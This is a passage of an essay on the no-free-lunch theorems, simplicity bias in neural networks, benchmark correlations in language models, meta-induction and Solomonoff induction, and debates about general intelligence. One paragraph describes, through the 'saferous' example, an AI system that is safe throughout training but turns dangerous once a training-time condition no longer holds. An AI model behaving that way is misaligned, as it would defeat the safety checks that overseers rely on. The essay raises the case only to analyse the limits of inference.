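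About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any given set of 64 training labels. A learner that picked one of these functions at random did no better than chance, as the counting proof implies. The strongly biased network did far better than the weakly biased one on simple targets, but both did poorly on very complex targets. Averaged over all 2¹²⁸ targets, the three learners would perform equally well.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weakly biased network produces the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as a uniform choice would. That bias is still too weak to offset the much larger number of complex functions. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions, so the probability of each function has to halve to compensate. If it fell by a factor of only 2^0.9 per bit, functions of complexity 110 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity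 10. The strongly biased network comes close to an exact balance, much as Solomonoff's weights do, so no level of complexity is much more likely than another before training, and the training data can determine which functions it learns.

Mingard and colleagues also tried excluding all functions above a chosen complexity. When this limit was above the target's complexity, the random picker's error rose steadily with the limit, while the strongly biased network's error barely changed. A learner can therefore keep complex functions available with little increase in error, provided that it favours simple ones.

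Similar patterns appeared with photographs and handwritten digits, where weakening the bias made networks generalise worse. Those functions are too large for the full calculation, so the argument there relies on the results resembling those of the small experiment. Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all. They think much recent progress in systems like GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the training procedure introduces.

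Researchers only partly understand why networks have this bias. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and others that an unexpectedly large share of a wide network's possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Small networks resemble short programs, but nobody has shown that the bias extends to short programs in general.

A bias towards simplicity may not always be right for real problems, even if it is right on average, because a simple solution can be wrong. A network might learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, which works on any test made from similar photographs but fails on a cow at the beach. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that when engineers have failed to solve a problem for decades, an easy solution is probably a shortcut of this kind. It proposes using a small network to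 detect such shortcuts, since anything a small network solves easily may be one.

### How orderly real datasets are

A bias towards simplicity helps only if real problems are simple. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) compressed datasets to test whether they are. A compressed file and the program that unpacks it together describe the data, so their combined size is an upper limit on the length of the data's shortest description.

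| Dataset | Compressed size | Compressed size after random shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews (text) | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
| LibriSpeech (recorded speech) | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

If every possible text file of the original length were equally likely, the chance of one this compressible would be below 10⁻¹²⁹²⁹¹³⁹⁸⁷. But any file in which some symbols are more common than others would also be improbably compressible, so the comparison with shuffled data is more informative. Shuffling changes only the order of the symbols, so the extra 443 MB for the reviews measures structure in how the symbols follow one another. The difference for speech is much smaller in proportion, perhaps because the general-purpose compressor is poor at finding patterns in sound.

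Learning depends more on whether the labels can be compressed once the inputs are known. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks as compressors. Suppose someone has 50,000 photographs and needs the label for each, chosen from ten possible labels. Sending the labels directly takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits each, or about 166,000 bits. If the sender also provides a network that gives each correct label a probability of 80%, the labels need only about 0.32 bits each, or 16,000 bits. Sending the network saves space if it fits into fewer than 150,000 bits.

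To make the networks small enough, Goldblum and colleagues trained them with only a few hundred to a few thousand adjustable parameters, which they stored at low precision. The code to run a network took about 2.5 kilobytes. Even including the parameters and code, the compressed labels of CIFAR-10 and of most of the tables they tried were well below the length of the labels written out directly.

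They also used the calculation to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. Random labels are almost certainly incompressible, so no classifier can save more bits on the labels than it takes to describe the classifier. With enough examples, any classifier of limited size therefore does little better than guessing, even on the examples it trained on. A network that fits 50,000 random labels has to contain about 166,000 bits of information about them. The small Inception network has 1.6 million parameters, more than enough to store that information, which is why Zhang and colleagues could train it to fit random labels.

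One method may not work everywhere, even if all the data are compressible. The short descriptions of two datasets may have nothing in common, and every method can still tie on a set of simple problems, as with the functions that have a single good recipe. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also tested single methods on several kinds of problem.

### One method on different kinds of problem

Convolutional networks are designed for images, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related and that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. Goldblum and colleagues gave such a network tables of data on topics such as airline delays and advertisement clicks. They turned each row into an image by making every entry a pixel, so there was no meaning in which entries were neighbours.

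The network still learned to classify the rows well. Goldblum and colleagues could also guarantee much of this performance from the size of the compressed network. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new cases is at most

training error + √((*K* × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*)),

where *K* is the length of the compressed network in bits and *n* is the number of examples. For instance, a network of 5,000 bits that makes 10% errors on 100,000 examples will, with 99% probability, make at most about 23% errors on new ones. The formula does not mention images or tables. It rewards any network that fits the data and has a short description.

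The experiment is evidence of broad competence because it shows that a method built for images can also learn from tables, but it leaves open whether the method performs as well as ones designed for tables.

Language models showed the bias more directly. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas built from the number 2, the position *i*, addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, the formula (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured the probability that versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, assigned to each sequence. The probability fell roughly exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence got longer, and the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences more probability than the smallest did.

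GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text, so it could have learned this bias. To separate the effects of training and design, Goldblum and colleagues had GPT-2, an earlier model, generate sequences of two symbols before and after training. They scored each sequence by the length of the block it repeats, so 0, 1, 0, 1 scores 2. Even untrained models produced repetitive ten-symbol sequences far more often than chance would. The table gives the average score for 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each source.

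| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, large | 46.34 |

The difference between the untrained models and random choice is statistically beyond doubt but less than half a point. On long sequences, nearly all of the bias came from training on human text. The score counts only exact repetition, so it would miss other kinds of simplicity. These figures give more support to the claim that text is orderly and models learn its order than to the claim that the design of a language model is enough.

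Later researchers trained networks on sequences generated by random programs, aiming to approximate Solomonoff induction without human data. Ebtekar and colleagues note that the training sequences cannot fully explain the networks' success on new sequences, so part of the explanation must be a bias the networks had before training.

Engineers usually choose small networks for small datasets and large ones for large datasets. In their last experiment, which concerned dataset size, Goldblum and colleagues averaged the outputs of a small image network (GoogLeNet) and a large one (ViT or Swin). A penalty kept the large network's share down unless it fitted the training data better.

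| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Swin | 74.7% | 64.2% | 83.6% |
| GoogLeNet and ViT combined | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |
| GoogLeNet and Swin combined | 93.8% | 75.4% | 83.2% |

In five cases out of six, the combination scores within half a point of the better of its two networks. The exception is CIFAR-100, where adding ViT lowered the score by about three points. So one rule can work for both small and large collections of photographs, but it requires running two networks. All three datasets consist of photographs, so the experiment does not test other domains.

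Goldblum and colleagues describe several of their experiments as proof of concept and acknowledge that mathematics cannot establish what real datasets in general are like. Published datasets are also subject to a selection effect, because people tend to publish data from which something can be learned rather than, for example, a collection of lottery draws.

Networks can also fail on simple problems. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the design behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they cannot run many short programs that need more steps. Studies have found them failing on simple problems with a nested structure. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that real data and networks share a bias towards low complexity, but raise the old question of which reference machine that complexity is measured against.

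### Whether success on one test predicts success on others

Another kind of evidence comes from comparing many finished models. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The common element, called the general factor, typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's scores. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in language models.

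Researchers started with 3,862 models from a public website and cut the list to 591 by removing near-copies, models that had since disappeared, and models of the same size with similar names. Each model had scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. The scores were positively correlated, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, according to Krakauer (2026). Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. Krakauer's paper, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, extended the work to the best-known models and followed it over time.

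Krakauer used principal component analysis, which treats each model as a point in a space with one axis for each test. If the scores rise and fall together, the points lie close to a line. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out, and its share of the total spread measures how well one number can summarise all the scores. If five tests all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, the share is (1 + 4*r*)/5. It ranges from 20% when the tests are unrelated to 100% when they are perfectly correlated.

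The share was 90% for 19 models with scores on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science).

If tasks were drawn from a uniform distribution, every model's expected score on each task would be the same as a guesser's, and differences between models would be due to luck. Luck on one task is unrelated to luck on another, so about half of the correlations between tasks would be negative. Krakauer simulated unrelated scores by shuffling each benchmark's results among the models 10,000 times. The first component's share exceeded 41% in only one shuffle in twenty and never reached 90%.

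The benchmarks therefore have something in common that some models handle better than others, but it could be shared content as easily as a shared ability. Language models train on overlapping collections of internet text, which may contain material useful for all five benchmarks. Developers also know the benchmarks and work to raise their models' scores on them. In Chollet's terms, the correlations may reflect skill that developers have produced with training data, rather than a common ability to learn. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor measures intelligence or achievement.

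Steady progress is another confound. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so even unrelated abilities would appear correlated in a sample that spans several years. Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark and compared how far models were above or below the trend. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Progress over time therefore explains part of the pattern but not most of it. The adjustment does not control for shared training data.

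Krakauer then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, arrived in the last period. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension appeared, separating models that search deeply from models that recall widely. The fall to 64% is very weak evidence because it comes from only four models. Even with eight models, shuffled scores give a share above 61% one time in twenty, and smaller groups produce high shares by chance more often. Krakauer calls the second dimension suggestive and says it needs more data.

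The fall between the two middle periods has better support. On all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes this to developers trying different approaches after a time when nearly all of them built larger versions of the same design. Seven models is still a small group, and there is another possible explanation. As models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, the differences between them shrink and chance accounts for more of what is left. This lowers the correlations even if the models have not diverged.

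Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides specialisation. After subtracting the first component, seven of the ten correlations are negative, and the average is −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that gains in one ability come at the expense of another, but most of the negative average follows from arithmetic. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the first component, so each model's remaining scores must sum to nearly zero. If five quantities with similar spreads always sum to zero, their average correlation is −1/4, whatever they measure. The pairs that remain positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlates with advanced science (0.59), and school arithmetic correlates with programming (0.53).

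These percentages describe how consistently the same models do better than others across tasks, not how many things a model can do. The general factor would be strong even if every model were excellent at arithmetic and hopeless at drawing, as long as the better models were slightly ahead in both. Evidence of broad competence has to come from the scores themselves, on tasks that resemble the ones people care about.

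The correlations matter more for anyone who wants to rank models by a single number. For example, the research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such a scale is a fair summary to the extent that scores on its tests rise and fall together, and scores on some tests do not. In Krakauer's data, HumanEval scores correlate at only 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge.

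## Whether past success can justify a general method, 2008 to 2026

The results with neural networks suggest a reply to the no-free-lunch theorems, which is that experience has already shown which biases work, so nobody has to guess which problems will arise. Engineers reason this way whenever they choose a program for its record on earlier tasks. Goldblum and colleagues did the same when they inferred from real datasets that a bias towards simplicity suits real-world problems.

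Arguing from past success already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so Hume's objection applies here too. The same kind of circular reasoning can also support the opposite policy. A rule that always expects patterns to reverse has failed so far, so applying it to its own record predicts that it will succeed from now on.

### Learning which bias to use

Finding out which bias works is itself a learning problem, so the theorem for learning applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this by counting. They assume, in the learner's favour, that it sees the complete function behind every past problem. With *n* inputs and *k* labels, there are *k*ⁿ possible functions, which can be numbered. A history of *N* problems is then a single function that maps each problem's place in the sequence to the number of the function that came up there. After *m* problems, (*k*ⁿ)ᴺ⁻ᵐ histories remain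 possible, and each of the *k*ⁿ functions comes next in exactly (*k*ⁿ)ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them.

Suppose a taster faces four problems in turn, each with three recipes that pass or fail. All three recipes pass in the first problem, all three fail in the second, and all three pass in the third. This record does not justify judging every recipe in the fourth problem by tasting one, because it rules out none of the 8 possible tables of results. If the first recipe passes, four tables remain, and the second recipe passes in two of them, so its chance of passing is still one half.

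Because this count weights all histories equally, it shows that a good record supports a bias only for someone who already expects later problems to be like earlier ones, not that experience is worthless. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) applies similar reasoning to statistical analysis. Any procedure for checking whether an analyst's assumptions are adequate must specify what to check and what counts as adequate, so it needs assumptions of its own.

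Ebtekar and colleagues find the same gap in AI safety. Suppose engineers train a system until all its responses are safe, but a condition that held throughout training no longer holds once people use the system. Following Goodman's "grue", they call a response "saferous" if it is safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every training example is both safe and saferous, so the examples alone do not show whether the system's responses will stay safe or become dangerous when the condition no longer holds.

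Ebtekar and colleagues use a model to test whether evolution can justify a general method, since the earliest microbes knew very little and some of their descendants learn well. The model uses their functions on the numbers 0 to 18. Each creature in an infinite population is born computing one such function. Every day brings one input, and only the creatures that return it unchanged survive. Suppose the original population contains every function equally often, and the inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. One creature in 6,859 is left, and all the survivors have a perfect record, but only 1 in 19 of them will survive a new input on the fourth day, the same fraction as on the first.

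A small bias at the start changes this result. Suppose one creature in a million begins with the function *f*(*x*) = *x* and the rest are spread evenly as before. After three days of new inputs, creatures with this function make up less than 1% of the survivors, but they make up 71% after five days and 98% after six. Selection can amplify a useful bias quickly, but only if one already exists. A head start would not help creatures with the rival cubic, because they die on the day the input is 0.

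Ebtekar and colleagues think that real evolution started with a useful bias. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that small circuits can compute would have appeared more often than others. This may well explain why living things can learn, but it does not justify induction from scratch, because people know about molecules through induction.

### Following the methods that have done best

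One response is to look for a method that succeeds whenever any available method does, rather than try to prove that a method will succeed. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction in roughly this way in the twentieth century. In 2008 the philosopher Gerhard Schurz gave the idea a new form, meta-induction, which means predicting by following the available methods that have predicted best so far.

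The simplest version of meta-induction copies whichever method has the best record so far, and it can fail badly. Suppose one method always predicts heads, another always predicts tails, and the coin lands tails, heads, tails, heads and so on. If this version starts by copying the method that predicts heads and returns to it whenever the two are tied, it is wrong on every toss, although each method is right half the time. Wolpert used this version to explain why meta-induction works. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replied that this version is not optimal on every sequence.

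A better version takes a weighted average of all the methods' predictions. Each prediction is a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability of heads, and the loss in each round is the distance between the prediction and the outcome. On the alternating coin, the average stays near one half and does about as well as either method. In general, with *N* methods and *T* rounds, its total loss exceeds that of the best method by at most

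√((*T*/2) × ln *N*).

This difference is called regret. The bound is a standard result in the field of prediction with expert advice. It holds for any sequence, even one chosen by an opponent who knows how the averaging works.

| Methods | Rounds | Largest possible regret | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 152 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,517 | 0.15% |
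| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 263 | 2.6% |

The proof uses the total weight of the methods. Each method starts with a weight of 1, and after a loss of *L* its weight is e^(−η*L*), where η = √(8 ln *N* / *T*). With *N* = 100 methods and *T* = 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.061, so each unit of loss reduces a method's weight by about 6%. If the best method's total loss is *B*, the final total weight is at least e^(−η*B*), because it includes that method's weight.

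The average can lose heavily only when methods with a lot of weight lose heavily, and their weights then shrink. By an inequality due to Hoeffding, a round in which the average loses *a* multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−η*a* + η²/8). If the average's losses add up to *A*, the final total weight is therefore at most *N* × e^(−η*A* + *T*η²/8). Comparing the two limits on the final weight gives

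*A* − *B* ≤ (ln *N*)/η + *T*η/8.

In the example with 10,000 rounds, each term on the right is about 76, which makes 152 altogether.

Schurz uses this result to answer Hume in two steps. First, the mathematics justifies meta-induction without any assumption about the world. Second, ordinary inductive methods have predicted best so far, so a meta-inductivist should follow them for now. Prophecy could also join the pool of methods, since nothing counts against it in advance, but it lacks a record of successful predictions.

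The bound covers only the methods in the pool. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, objects that the argument needs a form of optimality that can handle a growing pool. This seems fair, because scientists keep inventing methods. A method invented in round 9,000 has no total loss over 10,000 rounds for the bound to compare.

### Why the bound does not contradict the theorems

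Averaged over all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 10,000 tosses, every method, including meta-induction, has a total loss of exactly 5,000. This is because a prediction of *p* loses 1 − *p* if the coin lands heads and *p* if it lands tails, which averages one half per toss. However, if 100 methods guess independently, the luckiest will typically lose only about 4,875. Meta-induction is then about 125 behind, which is within the limit of 152.

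The same limit is much more valuable when the sequence is orderly. If one method is wrong on only 500 tosses, meta-induction loses at most 652, whereas someone who committed to a different method could easily lose 5,000. Meta-induction therefore never falls far behind any method in the pool and sometimes finishes thousands ahead of others. Its average over all sequences is still no better than any other method's, because orderly sequences are a tiny fraction of the total.

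Schurz makes the same point about infinite sequences. A uniform distribution assigns zero total probability to the sequences on which meta-induction does better than inferior methods in the long run. These sequences are uncountably many and are the only ones on which an intelligent method can succeed, so he argues that nobody should rule them out from the start.

Wolpert accepts the mathematics but denies that it solves Hume's problem. He thinks meta-induction benefits from a "head-to-head minimax distinction", the kind of difference in margins that he and Macready described in 1997. He argues that such differences give no reason to prefer one method to another under conventional Bayesian decision theory. This is right for someone with a definite prior, who should choose the method with the lowest expected loss. Someone who does not trust any single prior has more reason to care about a guarantee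 that holds on every sequence.

Wolpert also thinks the guarantee is weak in practice, because scientists consider only a few theories at a time and do not switch after every observation. The formula partly supports this. With three theories and 100 occasions to compare them, the limit on regret is about 7% a round, which could easily be larger than the differences between the theories.

A further objection is that whenever cross-validation does worse than chance in choosing between the majority and anti-majority models, anti-cross-validation does better. For example, if the five tasted bowls of oatmeal are all good and the other three are all bad, cross-validation is wrong about all three and anti-cross-validation is right. Wolpert concludes that no such method is guaranteed to succeed whenever some method does.

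Schurz replies that meta-induction would catch up if anti-cross-validation were in its pool. That is true over many rounds with feedback. In the oatmeal example, however, the learner must predict all three bowls at once, so it cannot find out which method predicts better. The guarantee covers repeated prediction, which is only part of what people mean by learning.

### As many priors for one method as for the other

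Wolpert calls it simply wrong to say that the theorems rest on a uniform prior. His main evidence is his earlier result that, for any two methods, as many priors favour one as the other. Schurz answers that averaging uniformly over priors brings in a uniform prior at a higher level. His example is a coin whose probability of heads, *p*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The expected probability of heads is then the integral of *p* from 0 to 1, which is 1/2.

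Schurz's conclusion is right, but his example omits an important point that appears with a second toss. A method's expected score under a mixture of priors is the average of its expected scores under each prior, with the same weights. Averaging over priors is therefore equivalent to using one averaged prior, and the result depends on which priors are included.

| Two tosses | Average over all possible priors | Average over coins with a fixed bias |
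|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Averaging over all priors leaves the chance of a second head after a first at 1/2, so the first toss provides no information about the second. Averaging over coins instead raises the chance to 2/3, the value that Laplace's rule gives. Wolpert's tie requires the average over all possible priors, and nearly all of these are as patternless as nearly all functions, because they assign unrelated probabilities to the sequences.

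Wolpert admits that the phrase "as many" is also loose. When one of four recipes is good and the fourth has less than a 1/4 chance of being that one, a baker who always tries the first three does better than one who picks three at random. If all priors count equally, that happens under 37/64 of them, or about 58%, so here too the two methods balance only when the sizes of their advantages are counted.

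The result about priors therefore restates the original theorem for an averaged prior and does not independently support the claim that all methods are equivalent. Wolpert is still right on the narrower point that a prior does not favour any particular method merely because it is non-uniform.

Wolpert and Schurz also disagreed about the prior behind the right-hand column. Wolpert thought Schurz recommended it, and objected that statistical physics succeeds with a uniform distribution over patterns instead. Schurz denied recommending it and said that meta-induction does not depend on any prior. He added that a prior in his sense is a degree of belief, which experiments on physical frequencies cannot refute.

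### Methods that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the learning algorithms in Wolpert's theorem "data-only" because they take only data as input. They argue that many standard algorithms also need a model, which supplies the inductive bias. The model is a list of candidate classifiers for a procedure that picks the one with the fewest mistakes, and a prior for a Bayesian learner.

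Two models from Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the difference. One contains the 361 straight lines on the numbers 0 to 18, and the other contains 361 cubics that all begin *x*³ − 4*x*². The same procedure fits the observations at 4, 8 and 11 perfectly with either model, returning *f*(*x*) = *x* from the first and the rival cubic from the second. Its success at other inputs therefore depends on whether it was given the right model.

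Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that we should judge a learning procedure relative to its model. By that standard, given enough examples, picking the classifier in the model that makes the fewest mistakes on them is clearly better than picking the one that makes the most. This is compatible with the textbook theorem that every learner fails on some task. If the procedure fails badly on a task, any learner that succeeds on it must be using a different model.

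This view also changes Hume's problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume made a logical error. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one, just as everyone has a mother but nobody is the mother of everyone. A baker may assume that ratings change gradually with the amount of sugar, and a doctor may assume that new patients resemble those in a trial. Neither has to assume that nature as a whole is uniform.

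Each of these assumptions still needs support, usually from earlier inferences that rest on assumptions of their own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this leads to a regress, which they say soon passes beyond machine learning and becomes the original problem of induction.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's answer works well for an engineer who knows something about the task, but it helps less with a general learner. If nobody supplies a model for each new problem, the learner has to choose one based on the data, which makes the whole system a data-only algorithm again. They also note that method and model are hard to separate in deep learning, where nobody writes out the list of candidate functions.

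### Simplicity relative to what one already knows

In September 2026 Ebtekar and colleagues proposed a bias for general learners that does not depend on an absolute notion of simplicity. They adopted Schurz's idea that a predictor has to compete only with methods available to people. For example, a statistician does not have to match the predictions of someone who already knows next year's sports results.

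They measure how accessible something is by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves it. A compressed file of *Hamlet* is shorter than the full text, but a computer with an internet connection needs only a one-line download command, and a person who knows the play by heart needs only the words "Text of *Hamlet*". The right measure of length therefore depends on all the information a learner already has, which they call its information vantage point.

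Formally, they run Solomonoff induction on a computer that can look up anything in a fixed store of background information. They score predictors by log loss, which is the logarithm, to base 2, of one divided by the probability given to the correct symbol. A prediction of 50% costs 1 bit, and a correct prediction of 90% costs about 0.15 bits. Their main theorem is that, for any rival predictor and any data,

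loss of the universal predictor − loss of the rival ≤ *I* + a constant.

Here *I* is the information the rival contains about the data that is not already in the store. It equals the number of bits by which the universal predictor's loss would fall if it were also given the rival's code.

Suppose the data are 1,000 fair coin tosses. A rival predictor whose code lists the results loses nothing, while the universal predictor loses about 1,000 bits. The rival's lead matches the amount of information its code contains about the tosses, which is also about 1,000 bits. An equally long code filled with unrelated random bits would give no such advantage.

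A second theorem limits how such a rival could arise. If a short program, possibly using random numbers, writes the code for a predictor, the information that the predictor contains about the data, beyond what is in the store, is on average at most the length of the program plus a constant. Each extra bit above this limit halves the maximum probability of reaching it by chance, so the probability of exceeding the limit by 20 bits is at most about one in a million.

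Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better than the universal predictor, which is the same kind of guarantee as Schurz's. They concede that the world may have no structure at all, and these theorems do not show that the predictor will be accurate.

They also think that the store solves most of the problem of choosing a reference machine. If a learner has access to a more suitable programming language, a short instruction is enough to find a translator for it in the store. They still have to choose one basic computer, though the choice matters less, and they propose a common standard that everyone could agree on. The way the store is organised is also a bias. Their example is Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible 410-page books. Directions to a book there would be as long as the book, so the library is useless as a store unless a librarian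 has put *Hamlet* somewhere special.

How much weight past success carries depends on how the learner uses its past data. Suppose the learner has seen a very long run of 0s. If the run is part of the sequence it has been predicting, the probability it assigns to a 1 shrinks towards zero as the run grows. That probability stays above a fixed level if the run is only background information for a new task, because the learner must also compete with methods that are judged on the new task alone.

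The strongest objections had appeared six months earlier in *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a chapter on the original form of the theory. The chapter starts from an argument Hilary Putnam made in 1963, which resembles Legg's later proof. No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, and nobody could use Solomonoff induction itself because it is incomputable.

Supporters of the incomputable universal predictor answer that people can approximate it. Sterkenburg replies that anyone who has to make a prediction must eventually stop improving the approximation. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is no longer universal. If no such rule exists, people cannot carry out the approximation. He concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. Adding a finite library of background information does not change this, because the result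 is still incomputable.

Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the method works, since the same family of predictors can be built without reference to short programs. These predictors are reliable because they give every hypothesis in a very large class some positive weight. The September proposal is partly consistent with this, because it replaces simplicity with accessibility.

Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their theorem requires log loss, which lets a predictor hedge by assigning probabilities. If each prediction must be a plain 0 or 1, some sequence makes the universal predictor wrong every time, although either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would be right at least half the time. The theorem also does not account for computing time. They suggest that real AI systems could aim for something like its guarantee, at least against rivals that use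 far less computing power.

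## Whether limited resources rule out generality, 2022 to 2026

A predictor that considers every program is very general, but it needs unlimited computing time. Brains and computers have limited time, memory and energy, and from 2022 several researchers argued that these limits force every real system to specialise. They often cited the no-free-lunch theorems in support, but the argument from limited resources is separate, because the theorems place no limit on computation.

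### Building the specialist instead of being one

Blake Richards began with the no-free-lunch theorem in a 2022 podcast interview, which Steven Byrnes quotes at length in *Response to Blake Richards*. Richards said that general intelligence is mathematically impossible if it means being good at literally anything. He added that the proof covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody needs an AI to do, and that no such proof exists for just the tasks people care about.

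For those tasks, Richards relied on intuition and experience with neural networks. He accepted that an intelligence as general as a human's is possible, and he did not rule out one somewhat more general. But he did not expect a single system to predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat about a grandmother's latest visit. Part of his evidence came from Gato, a DeepMind model trained on many unrelated tasks. He read its results as showing that training within a domain still helped more than training on everything at once.

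Yann LeCun reached a similar view without mentioning the theorem. He wrote in May 2022, in a list of "obvious facts" reproduced in Choe's (2022) *AGI vs. Human-Level AI*, that there is no such thing as artificial general intelligence because "even humans are specialized". He considered human-level AI a useful goal but thought larger models alone would not reach it. In a later talk in Paris, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he proposed the name "advanced machine intelligence" instead.

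Byrnes replied by rewording Richards's list to ask whether one system could *build* a system for each job, rather than fold proteins, manage traffic and make materials itself. This sounds more plausible because, although the jobs have little in common, working out what kind of system would do each one and then building it takes similar skills. Byrnes suggested that the mathematician John von Neumann, as a young man, might well have succeeded at any one of these projects if given the relevant literature, a computing cluster and 30 years. An AI as general as a very competent human would therefore not need to know how proteins fold. It could download AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, or try to invent it if it did not exist.

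Richards had considered a similar example, society as a whole, which is good at both art and science because it contains artists and scientists. He wondered how far anyone would call such a collection a general intelligence. Byrnes would readily call it one. Here they disagree mostly about what counts as a single system, which doesn't affect what the collection can do.

### Chess and human blind spots

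The dispute between LeCun and Demis Hassabis in December 2025 began after LeCun said on a podcast that human generality is an illusion. His main example, according to The Decoder, was chess. Playing well requires exploring a large tree of possible moves and remembering the branches, and he argued that human brains have too little memory and speed for that. Hassabis answered that it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

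LeCun and Hassabis are both right about the facts. LeCun's standard is specialist parity, which people fail to meet, while Hassabis is describing broad competence. The chess example does little to reassure anyone worried about superintelligence, because it shows that the best human in a field can be far below what is possible, which leaves plenty of room for machines to do better.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, write that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Some animals, for instance, navigate by echolocation much better than people can. They add that a human can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

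A short calculation confirms the claim about functions. Suppose a problem has 60 yes-or-no features and each combination either passes or fails. There are 2⁶⁰ combinations, so a table listing one function's result for each of them takes about 10¹⁸ bits. A system with a petabyte of memory, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, can hold less than 1% of that table. It can represent fewer than one in 2^(10¹⁸) of the possible functions.

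But the calculation uses only the size of the memory, so it applies equally to brains, chess programs and any future machine. It gives no reason to think that a specialist is better than a generalist. Nearly all the missing functions are also tables with no pattern, so a system could lack almost every possible function and still have every one that people want.

### What a Turing machine leaves out

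Hassabis supported his view by describing brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can carry out any program written on the tape. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same, so the comparison is fair except that a person's supply of paper is limited.

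It follows that no computation is closed to brains in principle. The idealisation leaves out three things that matter a great deal in practice.

One limited resource is time. If a chess program performs 100 billion simple operations a second, a person carrying out the same program by hand, at one operation a second, would need more than 3,000 years to reproduce one second of its computation.

Memory is another limited resource. A short program could play chess perfectly by looking up the best move in a complete table, but the table would have to cover more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and nobody could store it.

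The third is data, or more exactly the step from data to a program. A universal machine can run any program it is given, but a learner has to find the right one. Extra time and memory do not help with the earlier puzzle about functions on the numbers 0 to 18, because after three observations every answer at 0 is still equally common among the functions that fit. Putnam showed that no computable method can learn every computable sequence, so even unlimited data would not make the claim literally true for predicting sequences. For each such sequence there is a program that predicts it, and a brain could in principle run that program, but this is weaker than saying that one brain, or one learning method, could learn them all.

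Universality is also very common. A home computer from the 1980s is an approximate Turing machine in the same sense as a brain, so universality cannot explain why people invented chess and those computers did not. The difference must come from their programs and resources.

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete, but their reply that real resources are limited does not depend on that doubt. The reply is a good answer to a claim about what brains could do with unlimited resources. It does not answer Hassabis's other claim, that people have done a remarkable range of things with the resources they have.

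### Dividing energy among infinitely many tasks

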